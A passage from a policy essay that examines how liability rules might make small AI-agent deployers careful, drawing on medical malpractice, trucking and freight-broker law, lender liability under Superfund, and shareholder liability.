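Liability may still have helped by making accidents expensive and leaving a detailed record of them, but it did not automatically persuade doctors to improve. Silver and colleagues write that many ordinary members of the society opposed the safety effort and wanted to lobby for limits on lawsuits instead, as most other medical specialties did.

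The pooled files revealed patterns that no single hospital could have found, because each had too few accidents. The national database of AI incidents that Allen proposes could reveal similar patterns for AI agents, especially if it included settled claims that never reach the press.

### Making hospitals liable for their doctors

In a 1994 article, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed making hospitals liable for malpractice by the doctors who treat patients in them, including doctors who aren't employees. Doctors would no longer be personally liable for that care. This arrangement, known as enterprise liability, goes further than ordinary vicarious liability, which adds an employer as a defendant but usually leaves the employee liable too.

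Making hospitals liable instead of individual doctors would give patients one defendant to sue, rather than several who blame each other. A hospital faces enough claims for an insurer to learn from its record. It can also change staffing, equipment and procedures that an individual doctor doesn't control, and it has more money than most doctors. Mello and colleagues support the idea for similar reasons. The main risk is that doctors might take less care without personal liability, although the Texas findings suggest that they already have little of their own money at stake.

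The Clinton administration considered a version of Abraham and Weiler's proposal in 1993 that would have made health plans liable, but retreated after doctors objected. Since then, more liability has shifted to organizations because hospitals and other companies have hired more doctors for business reasons. American Medical Association surveys found that the share of doctors in private practice fell from about 60% in 2012 to 42% in 2024. Patients of employed doctors can generally sue the employer, but in most private hospitals they can still sue the doctor as well. Few American institutions have the exclusive liability that Abraham and Weiler proposed, so its effect on safety remains largely untested.

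A hospital's insurance can also run out. Crittenden Medical's *Insurance Shake-Up* reports that malpractice verdicts of at least $10 million rose from 116 in 2016–2018 to 160 in 2022–2024, and that many insurers have responded by reducing coverage limits. Hospitals often have their own assets to pay claims above those limits, but a small AI agency working for a large company does not. Shifting liability to the large company would therefore help victims most where that company had enough money to pay and enough control to change how the agency ran its agents.

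### How AI deployers differ from doctors

A small AI deployer may lack some of the reasons doctors have to be careful. Doctors train for years, often see the people they hurt, and can lose hospital privileges after repeated mistakes. Being sued also takes up their time and distresses them, even when an insurer pays. Because these pressures already keep many doctors careful, the small effects of liability found in malpractice studies may understate how much more careful it could make a deployer whose agent harms strangers.

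A deployer's precautions may also respond more readily to financial incentives than a surgeon's, since a surgeon can't decide in advance never to have a lapse of attention. Before switching an agent on, a deployer can compare the cost of restricting its access to a production database with the likely saving in damages or premiums. This advantage disappears when the danger comes from a flaw in the model that the deployer doesn't know about.

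Doctors' shrinking insurance coverage is a more direct warning. Silver and colleagues recommend that states with minimum insurance requirements raise them with inflation. For AI agents, the minimum would also have to rise with the number of customers exposed, which can grow much faster than prices.

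## Vicarious liability, tested on trucking

Vicarious liability makes one person or business pay for a wrong that another committed, even if the one who pays was not careless. A small agency with $200,000 in assets might run AI agents for a retailer worth hundreds of millions. If the retailer had to pay for the agency's mistakes, victims could collect in full and the retailer would have a reason to check how the agency worked. American trucking is a useful test of such rules because most trucking companies are tiny, one crash can cost many times what they own, and larger businesses arrange much of their work.

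### Vicarious liability and negligent hiring

Employment is the standard case of vicarious liability. Under the general American rule, quoted in a ruling published by the Vermont Judiciary, an employer is liable for a wrong its employee commits within the scope of the job. If a warehouse worker carelessly drives a forklift into a visitor, the employer pays, even if it trained the worker well. If the worker drove carefully and the accident happened anyway, the employer owes nothing under this rule, because the worker did nothing wrong.

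A business usually isn't vicariously liable for an independent contractor, such as a plumber who chooses how to do the work. To tell employees from contractors, courts mainly ask whether the business had the right to control how the person worked. A business can still be liable for a contractor's work on some especially dangerous jobs, or when the work involves certain duties that the business can't delegate.

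A business can still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing a contractor. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), a trucking case, the U.S. Supreme Court described negligent hiring as failing to take reasonable care when employing a contractor for work that carries a risk of physical harm. The victim has to show that the business knew or should have known the contractor was unsafe.

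A company that faces only negligent-hiring claims can check a contractor's record, keep a copy and then worry much less about accidents. Under vicarious liability, it would also pay for the contractor's later mistakes, so it would have a reason to keep monitoring the contractor after signing the contract and to buy less of the risky work.

### Why a solvent principal can make a contractor careful

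Kornhauser (1982), in *An Economic Analysis of the Choice Between Enterprise and Personal Liability for Accidents*, and Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, asked when it matters whether liability falls on the worker or on the principal, the economists' term for the party that assigns the work. It matters little if the worker can pay for any accident and the two can bargain easily. A liable principal would make careless workers bear the cost through their contracts, and a liable worker would charge more for dangerous jobs.

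Who is liable matters when the worker can't pay. If only the worker is liable, victims bear most of the loss, and the worker and principal don't account for it when they agree on a price and precautions. Making a solvent principal liable leads them to account for that loss.

Suppose a retailer hires the firm in the worked example to maintain its servers for a year. The firm has $200,000, its AI agent could cause $5 million in harm, and the work is worth $40,000. If the retailer is vicariously liable, victims collect $200,000 from the firm and the other $4.8 million from the retailer.

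| Expected yearly cost | Basic safeguards | Full safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's safeguards and losses | $3,000 | $20,400 |
| Retailer's liability | $48,000 | $9,600 |
| Total | $51,000 | $30,000 |

Full safeguards cost the firm another $17,400 but save the retailer $38,400. The retailer could add $20,000 to the firm's fee if it adopts them, and both would be better off. Without vicarious liability, the retailer would have no reason to make this offer, because strangers would bear the $48,000.

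### When the principal cannot see the safeguards

The bargain works only if the retailer can check that the firm has a test environment and an employee who approves risky changes. If the retailer can't check, the firm could take the extra $20,000 and keep only its basic safeguards.

The retailer could instead offer a bonus for a year without an accident. But the firm chooses full safeguards only when an accident would cost it at least $2.375 million, and it has $200,000, so the bonus would have to be at least $2.175 million. No retailer would pay that for $40,000 of work. It would do better to end the contract, since it would expect to pay $48,000 in damages if the work continued with basic safeguards. Ending the contract is also better for society than continuing with basic safeguards, but it loses the $10,000 net benefit of working with full safeguards.

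Sykes also showed that vicarious liability can make a contractor less careful when the principal can't observe how much care it takes. If the principal pays the victims and never recovers the money from the contractor, it has in effect insured the contractor for free, so the contractor's own assets are no longer at stake. A long relationship reduces this problem because the contractor stands to lose the years of profitable work it expects.

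Principals may hire contractors to escape liability, but also because they can't easily monitor employees. Trucking provides evidence of the second, more innocent reason. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that as on-board computers made driving easier to monitor in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the industry moved from drivers who owned their trucks toward company-owned trucks. Companies apparently preferred employees when they could monitor their driving. A company may likewise hire an outside AI agency because it lacks the skills to supervise AI agents, although it may also be glad to avoid the liability.

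### Is an AI agent an employee or a tool?

The law is unsettled on whether a deployer is liable for its AI agent's actions as it would be for an employee's. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." On this view, an AI agent is more like a tool than an employee. If a bookkeeping company's AI agent deletes a supplier's records, the supplier has to show that a person was careless, for example by giving the agent too much access, unless some form of strict liability applies.

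If a human bookkeeper had carelessly deleted the same records, the supplier would not need to prove that the company was careless in hiring, training or supervising that person. A company can therefore reduce its liability for the same mistake by replacing an employee with an AI agent. Several scholars want to close this gap. Lior (2020) proposed making a business liable for the wrongs of the AI systems it uses, as it is for those of its employees. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should judge AI systems by objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind them responsible.

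Such a rule needs a way to decide whether the AI agent did something wrong, since an employer doesn't pay for every accident its employees cause. A court could ask whether a careful bookkeeper would have deleted the records. That test works for tasks people also do, but less well when an AI agent makes thousands of changes an hour that no person could review. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests imposing legal duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. A court could then ask whether an agent had broken one of those duties, and if it had, someone else would pay.

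Deployers also can't motivate an AI agent the way employers motivate people, because it has no wages or career to lose. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt warns that the usual remedies, including incentives and monitoring, may work poorly for systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. But a deployer can restrict an AI agent's permissions far more completely than an employer can restrict a person, so liability could still greatly affect the safeguards around it.

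Courts have given little weight to the idea that the software itself is responsible. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that they couldn't have foreseen it.

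*Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, takes a different approach. In 2024, a federal judge let the plaintiff argue that Workday was the legal agent of the employers that used its software, because they had allegedly handed part of their hiring decisions to it. In May 2025, the judge allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants nationwide. The alleged agent is Workday, not its software, and the reasoning depends on discrimination statutes, so the case doesn't establish that every business using an AI agent is liable for it as an employer is for an employee.

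The question matters most for deployers that can pay. If an AI agent counted as an employee and most of its errors counted as wrongs, these deployers would pay for accidents that their safeguards failed to prevent. As with strict liability, that would discourage them from running agents that cost society more than they earn. The firm with $200,000 would keep basic safeguards either way. Vicarious liability normally helps because a richer employer can pay damages that a poor employee cannot. When an AI agent's deployer is poor, nobody richer is liable unless the law also holds the deployer's customers, owners or suppliers responsible.

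### When a large company hires a small deployer

If the retailer hires an outside agency to run purchasing agents, a court would probably start from the rule on independent contractors and ask who controlled the work. That may depend on details such as who set the agents' permissions, who approved their orders and whose staff could stop them. Insisting on approving every large order would be a sensible precaution, but it would also create evidence of control that could make the retailer vicariously liable.

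Negligent hiring doesn't require control, but the *Montgomery* definition covers work that carries a risk of physical harm. An AI agent that runs warehouse machinery would meet that definition more easily than one that edits records. Many American courts limit negligence claims by strangers whose losses are only financial, and they disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. The retailer's clearest duties would often be in its contracts with its customers, which don't protect outsiders.

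A retailer might also choose an agency that is competent but too poor to pay for a serious mistake. In *Becker v. Interstate Properties* (1977), a federal appeals court predicted that New Jersey would hold a developer liable for hiring a contractor with too little insurance. A New Jersey appeals court declined to adopt that rule in 1988. American courts still generally hold that hiring a financially weak contractor is not careless in itself. Changing that rule would be a narrower reform than full vicarious liability, since the retailer could protect itself by asking for proof of adequate insurance.

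### The $750,000 minimum for truckers

Trucking relies first on compulsory insurance. Interstate carriers, the companies that haul goods for others, must usually have at least $750,000 available for crash victims, and carriers of certain hazardous materials need more. Victims also have unusually strong protection against disputes over coverage. A federal endorsement called the MCS-90 generally makes the insurer pay them up to the minimum even if the policy excludes the truck or driver. The insurer can then recover the money from the carrier.

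The amount dates from the 1980s and would be about $2.3 million today if it had kept up with consumer prices since 1985. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses, so the minimum covers less than 6% of the social cost of a single death. Court awards vary widely, and a victim with modest lost earnings may receive far less than $13 million.

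In 2012, Congress told the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, to review the minimum insurance requirement. According to the OOIDA Foundation's *Analysis of the Volpe Report* (2018), the agency hired Volpe, a government research center, to study it. FMCSA reported to Congress in *Examining the Appropriateness of the Current Financial Responsibility and Security Requirements* (2014). According to METRO Magazine's *FMCSA* (2014), the agency found that catastrophic crashes were rare but that severe injuries could cost more than $1 million, and the study behind the report weighed better compensation and fewer crashes against the costs of a higher minimum.

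Crashes that cost more than the insurance minimum can account for most of the harm, although opponents of raising the minimum stress how few there are. Suppose 99 of every 100 crashes cost $20,000 each and the other costs $10 million. A $750,000 policy would cover 99% of the crashes in full but leave more than three-quarters of the total harm uncovered.

Miller's *FMCSA to Raise Minimum Levels for Carriers' Required Insurance* reported in April 2014 that the agency planned to raise the minimum. The agency asked for public comment that November but abandoned the attempt in 2017 (FMCSA, 2017) because it had too little data to proceed, according to Justia's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration June 5, 2017* (2017). Overdrive's *Liability insurance hike?* (2026) reports that the agency told Congress it still could not assess the requirements thoroughly, and FMCSA (2026) says it isn't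 working on a rule to change them.

Many freight brokers and customers already demand $1 million of cover, so raising the legal minimum to that amount would probably change little for their carriers. The long delay is more worrying for AI, because the regulator lacked the data to act even though the police record truck accidents and trucks display identification numbers. Regulators know far less about what AI agents' mistakes cost, so increases in the required cover would have to be automatic.

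### Carriers that close and reopen

A carrier with a bad record can get a clean one by closing and registering under a new name. Regulators call companies that do this chameleon carriers. These companies may be trying to avoid fines, orders to stop operating, high insurance premiums or unpaid judgments.

In a 2012 study, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, looked for new applicants whose registration details matched those of an older carrier with a reason to evade detection, such as a poor safety record. The number of such applicants rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. Of these, 18% had a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other new applicants.

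The comparison shows that the owners most likely to escape their records were running unusually dangerous trucks. It doesn't show that reopening made anyone drive worse, because carriers with bad records were probably more dangerous to begin with. Some matches may also have been innocent, such as a relative starting a separate business at the same address. At the time, the agency thoroughly checked new bus companies and household movers for this kind of evasion, but not ordinary freight carriers, which made up nearly all new applicants.

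Checking can fail too. In 2008, a bus crash near Sherman, Texas, killed 17 people. The operator appeared to be a continuation of a company that the agency had ordered off the road weeks earlier.

A vicarious-liability rule makes it less advantageous for a carrier to reopen under a new name, because the larger company that hired it can't disappear as easily. The rule also gives that company a reason to check who owns a carrier with no history. These private checks could matter even more for AI deployers, which have no trucks to move and usually aren't listed in any register.

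### Leased trucks and their drivers

Many drivers own their trucks and lease them, along with their services, to a larger carrier. In the mid-20th century, this arrangement made it hard for victims to tell who was responsible for a truck, and some carriers used leased trucks to avoid safety rules. The US Supreme Court described these abuses in *Transamerican Freight Lines v. Brada Miller* (1975).

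Federal rules now require the lease to give the carrier exclusive possession and control of the truck and complete responsibility for operating it. Federal safety rules also count the driver as the carrier's employee, even if they have agreed that the driver is an independent contractor. For many years, courts commonly held the carrier liable for the driver's negligence on this basis. In 1992, regulators added that the leasing rule was not meant to decide whether a driver is an employee or a contractor, and courts have since disagreed about how far a carrier is automatically liable. The carrier still can't avoid its safety duties by calling the driver a contractor.

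This rule is useful because it attaches responsibility to something visible. A leased truck runs under the carrier's registration only if the carrier allows it. Similarly, an AI agency often works under its client's login credentials. A similar rule could make the client liable for what an AI agent does with those credentials, however the contract describes the agency. The client could limit its exposure by granting narrower access, even if it knows little about the model. The rule would not help when an AI agent did damage through accounts that the victim itself had let the agency use.

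### Suing the broker

The leasing rule doesn't cover freight brokers, which match businesses that need to ship goods with trucking companies, known as carriers. About 28,000 brokers arrange transport for roughly a third of American freight, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, and more than 780,000 carriers haul it. C.H. Robinson (2026), one of the largest brokers, notes that nearly 90% of carriers have five trucks or fewer. When a small carrier's insurance runs out, injured people sometimes sue the broker, a practice the Congressional Research Service (2026) described shortly before the Court ruled on it.

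In *Sperl v. C.H. Robinson*, a driver working for a small carrier caused a crash that killed two people. The broker, C.H. Robinson, had given the driver detailed instructions and could impose fines for late delivery. A jury found the broker vicariously liable because of its control over the driver, and an Illinois appeals court upheld the $23,775,000 judgment in 2011.

Negligent-hiring claims have been more common, but federal appeals courts split two to two on whether a 1994 law blocked such claims against brokers. The law stops states from regulating the trucking industry's prices, routes and services, with an exception for safety rules concerning motor vehicles.

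*Montgomery* settled the disagreement. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his parked truck beside an Illinois road. C.H. Robinson had arranged for Caribe Transport, a carrier with only a "conditional" safety rating, to carry the load. Regulators had allegedly found problems with Caribe's driver qualifications, working hours, maintenance and crash rate. On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court held unanimously that Montgomery's claim concerned motor vehicles and could go ahead. It did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been negligent.

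Justice Kavanaugh covered much of the economic argument in his concurring opinion. In his view, carriers are in the best position to monitor their trucks and drivers, and brokers may often be badly placed to judge which carriers are safe. He added that brokers sometimes learn that a carrier is dangerous, and that federal law requires little of them beyond choosing a registered one. He expected brokers that acted reasonably to win most cases, but acknowledged that lawsuits and insurance would still be costly for them.

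How much a broker can find out about a carrier is therefore central. The Truck Safety Coalition (2025), a group that supported Montgomery, cited commercial services such as Carrier411, which automatically track changes in carriers' records. Those records can still be thin, because regulators have never given most carriers a safety rating. A retailer choosing an AI agency has even less information, since no public body inspects AI deployers or publishes records of their accidents.

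### The $604 million verdict

Two months after the ruling, a Texas jury heard a case over a 2021 crash in Mississippi. A truck owned by a small carrier, Lupus Superior, hit stopped traffic, killing the truck driver and three other people. The jury awarded $604 million in damages against the driver, the carrier and C.H. Robinson, which had arranged the load. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that the judge confirmed the verdict in October. C.H. Robinson is appealing.

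News reports disagree about the broker's share of the blame. Armchair Attorney Podcast, a trade program, puts the broker's share at 23%, the driver's at 45% and the carrier's at 32%, but Lockridge (2026) says in *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling* that the broker bore the largest share. Both may be right, because the podcast also reports that the jury found the driver was a "borrowed employee" working under the broker's control. If the broker is liable for the driver's 45% as well as its own 23%, its share is 68%. Under Texas law, a defendant more than 50% responsible can generally be made to pay all of the victims' damages.

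The largest part of the broker's liability would then be vicarious, which wasn't the issue in *Montgomery*. That makes the verdict a poor guide to what careful selection requires. C.H. Robinson says Lupus Superior had completed nearly 270 loads for its customers and held the highest federal safety rating before and after the crash. The victims' lawyers say regulators had flagged the carrier for unsafe driving.

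The parties also dispute what happened that night. Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson goes into damage control after $604 million verdict* reports, based on the records, that the broker knew the driver was ill, though it had apparently heard this from the carrier's dispatcher, not the driver. The broker and dispatcher were rescheduling the delivery when the driver, who had kept going, crashed. Testimony indicated that the driver had also gone far off route and falsified driving records. If this account is right, the broker could observe some of the danger but not the driver's decision to continue.

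Brokers now have a reason to check a carrier's safety, which helps them defend against negligent-hiring claims, and a reason not to instruct its drivers, since instructions can support a finding of control. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) calls this a tightrope. A company that hires an AI agency would face the same conflict. A legislature could avoid much of it by providing that safety measures, such as limiting an AI agent's access or demanding that someone stop it, don't count as evidence of control.

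Brokers have asked for a clear standard instead. On May 20, six days after *Montgomery*, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Stauber of Minnesota* (Stauber, 2026) proposed a federal standard of care for choosing carriers. In October, C.H. Robinson was still urging Congress to create one. A standard would tell a company what it has to check, but a company that had made those checks would have little legal reason to act on other warnings. That is a problem because, as Lupus Superior's rating shows, a carrier can pass an inspection and still have a driver who ignores the rules.

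### What happens to the crash rate?

The legal changes have already affected which carriers get work. *A Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* (LaPara and Griffin, 2026) reports that brokers are using fewer carriers and that some face soaring insurance premiums. C.H. Robinson's shares fell by nearly 30% in the weeks after it disclosed the verdict. The company, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, cites research suggesting that up to 20% of carriers could lose access to work because nobody knows what standard they must meet, rather than because of poor safety records.

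Whether crashes will fall depends on which carriers brokers drop. The roads should become safer if brokers avoid carriers with bad records. But if they avoid every carrier that is new or has little data, they will also exclude careful small businesses, while dangerous carriers with long, acceptable records keep getting work. Excluded carriers might also find work through less cautious brokers. Only a few months have passed since *Montgomery*, too few to measure any effect on serious crashes. The earlier disagreement among appeals courts does not offer a good comparison either, because large brokers operated under both rules at once and a single trip often crosses several states.

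There is no good direct evidence on higher insurance minimums either. Truck insurers have more data than the car insurers of the 1980s did, including roadside inspections and electronic records of drivers' hours, but better monitoring doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, studied the federal requirement to record driving hours electronically. Violations of the limits on working hours fell, but crashes did not measurably decline. Drivers for small carriers also received more citations for unsafe driving such as speeding, perhaps because they were trying to cover the same distance in less time.

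An AI agency under pressure from a client could respond similarly. If the client checked only whether an employee approved each transaction, the agency might approve them faster and less carefully. Checking a sample of approved transactions would be a better test than counting approvals.

Brokers can be judgment-proof too. As Kavanaugh pointed out, federal law requires carriers, but not brokers, to have crash insurance. Brokers must post a $75,000 bond, but it protects carriers and shippers against unpaid bills, not people hurt in crashes. Lawyers will pursue C.H. Robinson because it can pay, but a two-person brokerage with few assets has little more to lose from a fatal crash than the carrier it hired. If large brokers become more selective, some of the riskiest freight could move to small ones. A rule making companies liable for the AI agencies they hire would have the same weakness if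 agencies could find work through thinly capitalized intermediaries. The rule would need to reach the solvent business that ultimately wanted the work done or require the intermediary to carry insurance.

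## Liability of lenders, investors and parent companies

Victims of a small deployer may have no rich client of that deployer to sue, but a bank may have lent it money, a venture fund may own part of it, or a parent company may own all of it. These financiers often exist, and they seem like natural candidates to pay when the deployer can't, because they usually have more money and can set conditions before providing it. If they were liable to victims, they might insist on safeguards.

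### How a liable lender can make a borrower less careful

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that making lenders liable can cause more accidents. In this model, the lender can't see how careful the borrower is, and competition leaves the lender no spare profit. A lender that might have to compensate victims must therefore charge more for the loan. An accident bankrupts the borrower, so it pays the higher charge only if no accident happens. Its owners get nothing after an accident either way, so the higher charge leaves them with less to lose from one and less reason to take care.

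Suppose the owners of a start-up borrow $300,000 from a bank to run an AI agent for a year. If there is no accident, the business will be worth $440,000 at the end of the year, so the owners keep $140,000 after repaying the bank, ignoring ordinary interest. If there is an accident, the bank recovers its loan from collateral, the rest of the business becomes worthless and the victims lose $5 million. As in the earlier example, basic safeguards cost $1,000 and lower the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%.

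| Bank's liability | Extra charge for the loan | Owners keep if no accident | Value of basic safeguards to owners | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $140,000 | $1,400 | 1% |
| $1 million | $10,100 | $129,900 | $1,299 | 1% |
| $5 million | $102,000 | $38,000 | $380 | 2% |

A bank facing a liability of $5 million would charge an extra $50,500 if it expected basic safeguards. The owners would then keep $89,500, so the safeguards would be worth only $895 to them, and the owners would drop them. The bank foresees this and charges for a 2% risk instead. The victims can now collect in full, but accidents are twice as likely.

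In Pitchford's model, accidents are rarest when total damages equal what the owners could lose. Raising damages up to that point takes more from the owners after an accident, but any further increase falls on the lender, who recovers it from the owners in years without an accident. Pitchford therefore favors partial lender liability, or an equivalent requirement that owners invest a minimum amount of their own money. Partial liability can bring victims more of the lender's money.

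The effect depends on how large the extra charge is relative to what the owners expect to keep. If the start-up's owners expected to keep $3 million, a charge of $50,500 would reduce their stake by less than 2% and would probably not change how much care they take. Lender liability reduces care most in businesses with thin profits and the potential for large accidents, and many of the deployers it is supposed to reach fit that description.

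In *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (1995), Boyer and Laffont object that Pitchford's model takes the owner's wealth as given, although a liable lender would have a reason to look for richer owners. In a reply to other critics, Pitchford (2001) accepts that the perverse effect is weaker when the lender has bargaining power. Such a lender earns a profit on the loan and can return some of it as a reward for a year without accidents.

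### What the lender can see

If a fully liable bank could check the start-up's safeguards, the owners would switch to full ones. Full safeguards cost $20,000 and leave a 0.2% risk, for which the bank would charge about $10,000 extra. The owners would bear about $30,000 in total, compared with $51,500 for basic safeguards.

*Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, working paper 1994, final version 1997) also concludes that full liability produces the right amount of both care and lending when the bank has full information. Requiring the bank to buy insurance for the whole harm works equally well in that case.

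Their results change when the bank can see the borrower's precautions but not its profits. The borrower can hide some of its profit, for instance as perks or payments to related companies, so the bank earns less from a project than the project is worth to society. A fully liable bank therefore lends too little, so partial liability works better.

If the bank can see the borrower's profits but not its precautions, full liability stops too many worthwhile projects. It also fails too often to produce proper care, because the bank must leave the borrower a large reward for avoiding accidents and may prefer to save the money. Partial liability can solve this for very profitable projects. For others, the liability needed to make the bank pay for care is so high that the bank won't lend, and the government would have to subsidize the investment as well.

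The right share of liability also depends on how much care costs and how well it works. A court would struggle to find out either for a company's AI agents. Full liability is simpler to apply, but the case for it assumes that lenders know their borrowers well. *Environmental Risks*, a later study of bank liability, adds that liable banks refinance a firm more readily after an accident. Owners who expected this refinancing would have less reason to fear an accident.

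### Borrowing to shield assets

A lender with collateral is repaid before victims are, so it can reduce what they recover even when it owes them nothing. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) examines how the law should respond when owners borrow to leave victims less to collect.

They found that, for a given amount of borrowing, debt that ranks ahead of victims gives owners a better incentive to take care than debt that ranks behind them or money from outside shareholders. A lender that will recover its money even after an accident charges less, so the owners keep more if nothing goes wrong. But owners then borrow too much. Putting victims first would stop this, but lenders would charge more for the risk and owners would take less care. Making lenders liable as well would weaken care even further.

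Che and Spier conclude that both of these rules are worse than limited seniority, which ranks lenders ahead of victims only up to a certain amount. In the bookkeeping company's bankruptcy, the bank recovered its whole $300,000 loan and the supplier received $195,000. If the bank had priority for only $100,000, with the rest of its loan ranking behind other claims, the supplier would receive $390,000. The bank would lose $200,000, so it would be more cautious about lending money that the owners meant to take out of the company.

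Limited seniority lets the supplier recover only a fifth of its loss, and it doesn't add to the deployer's assets. It would matter most for established companies with equipment or property to pledge, which many AI deployers lack.

### Lenders under the Superfund law

The United States has tried lender liability for toxic waste. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, usually called Superfund, makes the owners and operators of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, however careful they were. Their liability has no cap, and the average cleanup cost about $25 million to $30 million in 1995. The law exempted lenders that held an interest in a property only as security and took no part in managing it, but didn't define taking part.

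In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court read the exemption narrowly. Fleet had lent money to a cloth-printing company that closed in 1981. Fleet then hired contractors to auction its collateral and remove unsold equipment. According to Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp*, inspectors later found 700 drums and 44 truckloads of hazardous material at the plant, and the government sued for nearly $400,000. The court held that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's management to affect waste disposal, even if it had never tried to do so.

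Judge Kravitch dismissed the worry that lenders would withdraw. In the judge's view, lenders would investigate borrowers' waste systems and charge careless borrowers more, and borrowers would improve their systems to get better terms. Boyer and Laffont point out that this reasoning assumes lenders can see what borrowers do.

American Banker's *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability* reports preliminary results from a bankers' association survey in which 63% of 7,041 lenders had rejected loan applications for fear of cleanup liability. A lawyer for the Federal Reserve told Congress that lenders were reducing credit to avoid liability, and a report by another bank regulator listed gas stations, dry cleaners, pest control firms and printers among the businesses hit hardest. This evidence calls for some caution because the bankers were lobbying for an exemption during a general credit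 shortage, and the survey counted a lender that had turned down one application the same as one that had turned down hundreds. Some of the rejected businesses may also have been too dangerous to deserve a loan.

The ruling also gave lenders a reason to stay out of borrowers' operations, since evidence of influence could make them liable. Freight brokers now face the same conflict. In 1992, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule saying that lenders could monitor borrowers without becoming liable, but a court struck it down in 1994 because the agency had no authority to decide who was liable. In September 1996, Congress settled the matter by passing a law under which merely being able to influence a borrower no longer makes a lender liable. A lender can be liable only if it takes charge of environmental compliance or runs the site as a manager would. It can inspect the site,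 write environmental conditions into the loan and demand a cleanup without losing its protection.

### What happened when lenders were let off

The 1996 law had a larger effect in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, where the *Fleet Factors* ruling was binding, than elsewhere. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) used this difference to test whether lender liability had led borrowers to pollute less. The study compared plants in those three states with plants in the rest of the country before and after the change, using EPA records matched to confidential census data.

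Plants whose lenders had escaped liability increased their on-site pollution by 13.7% relative to the others, and became 17.5% more likely to violate environmental rules at least once. Production did not measurably change. Smokestack emissions, which Superfund didn't cover, didn't measurably change either, so a general decline in environmental standards in those states is unlikely to explain the increase. The increase was larger among heavily indebted firms, firms closer to bankruptcy and plants using highly toxic chemicals, where a liable lender would have had the most reason to intervene.

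These results contradict Pitchford's prediction, and a 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* suggests why. Lenders facing more liability did offer worse terms, as Pitchford expected, but this gave firms a financial reason to become cleaner. Lenders may also have monitored firms more closely by making shorter loans, since a borrower has to satisfy the lender each time it renews. Lenders can also penalize small spills, which reveal carelessness before a disaster, provided that the borrower can't hide them and that the same precautions prevent both small spills and disasters.

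The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2021 version estimated a 36.6% fall in investment in one kind of pollution control, while the 2026 version estimated a 14.7% fall in investment in pollution-reducing technology. Only one group of neighboring states had the stricter rule, so something else that happened there after 1996 could explain part of the change. However, Bellon found no unusual shift in 12 measures of the states' economies, taxes and public finances. The study also provides little evidence about businesses that never opened because no bank would lend to them.

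Without liability, charging borrowers more for credit may not be enough to make them reduce risk. Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026), in *Priced Only When It Hurts*, found that American banks raised interest rates for polluters once regulators' stress tests made their own capital scarce. The increase was comparable to that from a drop of one or two notches in a borrower's credit rating, but emissions did not fall.

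A bank would find an AI deployer's safeguards harder to judge than drums of chemicals. It could ask whether the deployer keeps backups and sets a spending limit for an agent, but it would rarely know whether the limit was sensible. The Superfund evidence also concerns routine pollution, which a lender can see building up over several years, whereas an agent can destroy a database in seconds.

### Unlimited liability for shareholders

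Shareholders could pay instead of lenders. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that limited liability should not protect shareholders from claims by accident victims, who, unlike lenders, never agreed to bear the risk.

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that each shareholder owe only a proportional part of the unpaid damages, so that people would still buy shares. Someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the unpaid damages, however rich or poor the other shareholders were. Investors could still spread their money across many companies and trade shares freely.

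Joseph Grundfest objected that if shareholders were liable for the harm a company causes, shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors from whom nobody could collect, such as foreign funds and shell companies, so share prices would barely reflect the danger. Janet Cooper Alexander doubted that a court in one state could easily impose this liability on shareholders in other states. Collecting small sums from thousands of people would also be expensive. These objections are weaker for start-ups than for companies listed on a stock exchange, because a start-up has few shareholders and its lawyers know how to find them.

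There is some historical evidence that investors can tolerate more liability. California made shareholders proportionally liable for corporate debts until 1931, and Mark Weinstein found no clear change in share prices when the rule ended. Before the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks could lose their investment and then owe roughly the same amount again if the bank failed. Benjamin Esty found that banks under stricter versions of this rule held fewer risky assets. However, the rule mainly protected depositors and other creditors, and a bank's losses are easier to foresee than those caused by an AI agent.

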